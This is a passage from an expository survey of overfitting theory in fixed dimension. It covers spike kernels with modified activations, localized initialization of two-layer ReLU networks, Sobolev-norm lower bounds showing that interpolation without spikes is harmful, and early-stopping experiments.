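They built this into the kernel by adding a second kernel, with small height ρ and very small width, to a smooth one. If the second kernel is narrower than the distance between the two closest training points, which is about n^(−2/d), it adds almost nothing to the kernel matrix except ρ on the diagonal. Interpolating with the sum therefore gives ridge regression with the smooth kernel and penalty ρ, plus a narrow spike at each training point. The second kernel's small width is enough to make these spikes harmless, whereas in the lazy networks they are harmless only because d is large.

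If ρ and the width shrink at suitable rates as n grows, the interpolating function provably converges to the truth in any fixed dimension. Under stronger smoothness assumptions, it converges at the best possible rate up to a factor of log² n. Interpolation then performs as well as well-tuned ridge regression.

A network can mimic such a kernel through its activation function. Haas and colleagues replaced the ReLU by

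φ(u) = max(0, u) + 0.014·sin(100u + π/4).

The added wave is barely visible in a plot of φ, but its slope swings between about −1.4 and 1.4, which is as large as the slope of the ReLU itself, and the tangent kernel depends on slopes. When trained on 15 noisy points on a circle, a two-layer ReLU network with 20,000 neurons fitted the points with a smooth curve that passed far from the truth. With the modified activation, the network fitted them with sharp spikes and came close to the best possible test error. Replacing the modified activation with a plain ReLU after training removed the spikes and left the smooth estimate.

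The experiment used only fifteen points on a circle, so it is a proof of concept, and other amplitudes and frequencies gave worse results. The consistency theorem applies to kernels, and Haas and colleagues kept the network very wide so that it would behave like a kernel method.

### Confining neurons to small caps

In the 2026 version of *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan extended the idea to finite-width networks with the ordinary ReLU, where the spikes come from the initial weights. The task is regression with inputs uniform on the unit sphere and bounded noisy responses. Gradient flow on the squared error trains the hidden weights and biases.

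Nearly all the neurons are local. Each has a random centre c on the sphere, a weight vector w slightly longer than c, and a bias b of −1, so w·x + b is positive only when x lies in a tiny cap around c. The remaining neurons are global, with Gaussian weights and a bias of −1, and they typically respond to much larger parts of the sphere. Every neuron has a twin with the opposite output weight, so the network's initial output is exactly zero.

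Park and colleagues make the caps so small that, with high probability, no local neuron responds to more than one training point. In three dimensions with n = 1,000, their formula gives a cap radius of about 0.00005, whereas a training point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.06 away.

A gradient step on example i changes the prediction on example k in proportion to

(1 + x_i·x_k) × (the fraction of neurons active on both inputs),

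where the 1 comes from training the biases. In the high-dimensional theorems, the inner product between different inputs is small, and it doesn't matter that many neurons respond to both. Here the inner products can be as large as they like, because no local neuron responds to both inputs and the second factor is zero. Locality thus separates the training examples in three dimensions as near-orthogonality does in a million. Without a bias term it would be impossible, because every neuron would respond to half of the sphere.

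The kernel of the local neurons, restricted to the training points, is therefore exactly a multiple of the identity matrix. The rest of the argument follows Haas and colleagues. The global neurons learn a ridge regression estimate, and the local neurons fit the residuals. In the example, the spikes cover about three millionths of the sphere. Park and colleagues proved that, at every sufficiently late time, both the training error and the excess error tend to zero as n grows. They also proved that training converges to a network that fits the labels exactly and predicts well.

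The network must be extremely wide, because a given training point lies in the cap of only about one local neuron in a billion. With a ridge penalty of √n in the example, only about one neuron in 20 billion is global. The width that the proof requires in three dimensions grows like n¹⁰, up to logarithms, and the training time grows like n³. For a thousand examples, n¹⁰ is 10³⁰ neurons. Park and colleagues simulated the limiting kernel method in three dimensions instead of a network, and its excess error fell from 14% of the noise variance at n = 250 to 0.55% at n = 4,000.

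The starting weights depend on n and d but not on the data, and the neurons stay close to them throughout training. The theorem shows that gradient flow can overfit benignly in fixed dimension when the spikes are already present at initialisation. Park and colleagues leave open whether spikes could develop during training from an ordinary initialisation.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, used spikes to study interpolating networks without a training method. They considered a network drawn uniformly at random from all those of a given size that fit the data, and assumed that a much smaller network computes the true function. They added a part to the small network that produces one spike for each corrupted label, and the existence of the resulting network implies that a large share of the interpolating networks predict well. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted and the depth grows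 with n, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most about mε, up to logarithmic factors, where m is the width. This guarantee is tempered, but it is only an upper bound, so such random networks may do better.

### What the spikes cost

In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), Karhadkar and colleagues proved that interpolation without spikes must fail, for a wider range of norms and losses than before. They consider all functions that fit the noisy labels exactly and whose Sobolev norm is at most M times the smallest possible. The norm is based on the p-th powers of the derivatives up to order s. When s lies between d/p and 1.5d/p, the excess error of every such function stays above

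C·M^(−pd/(sp − d)),

however large n is. Earlier work was largely confined to p = 2. The extension matters for ReLU networks, whose functions have kinks and therefore no ordinary second derivatives, so that only s = 1 can apply to them. With p = 2, no whole-number dimension allows s = 1. With general p it is allowed whenever p lies between d and 1.5d.

The proof is again a volume argument. A constant fraction of the training points have clearly wrong labels and no neighbour closer than a constant times n^(−1/d). A function with a separate bump on every training point interpolates the data, so its norm is an upper bound on the minimum norm. An interpolating function whose norm is within a factor M of the minimum can't return to the correct values within a short distance of most of the wrongly labelled points. It is therefore wrong on a ball around each of those points, and the total volume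 of the balls doesn't shrink as n grows.

The spike constructions match the lower bound up to constants. In the case that Rakhlin and Zhai treated, d = 3, s = 2 and p = 2, the bound is proportional to M^(−6). If bumps as wide as the spacing between the points are made u times narrower, their total volume, and with it the error they cause, falls by a factor of u³, while their norm rises by a factor of √u. Their error is therefore also proportional to M^(−6), so no interpolating function with the same norm can improve on spikes by more than a constant factor. With just over three times the smallest possible norm, a function can have a thousandth of the error.

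In fixed dimension, whether overfitting is harmful therefore depends on how close a training method comes to the smoothest interpolating function. The theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues is about functions and does not establish whether gradient descent on a ReLU network stays within a constant factor of the minimum. The tempered overfitting seen in experiments suggests that ordinary networks don't produce spikes narrow enough to make interpolation harmless.

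Karhadkar and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets may need to stop before the model fits all the data. This is consistent with experiments by Mallinar and colleagues, who trained ResNets to distinguish 0 from 1 in photographs of house numbers with some labels flipped. As n grew, the clean test error approached zero with early stopping, but stayed roughly proportional to η when the networks were trained to interpolation.

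They also trained a ReLU network on inputs from a sphere in five dimensions, with responses equal to 1 plus Gaussian noise. Its training and test errors first fell together, and the test error came close to the best possible. Once the training error dropped below the noise variance, the test error began to rise, and it ended at about the same level for every large n.
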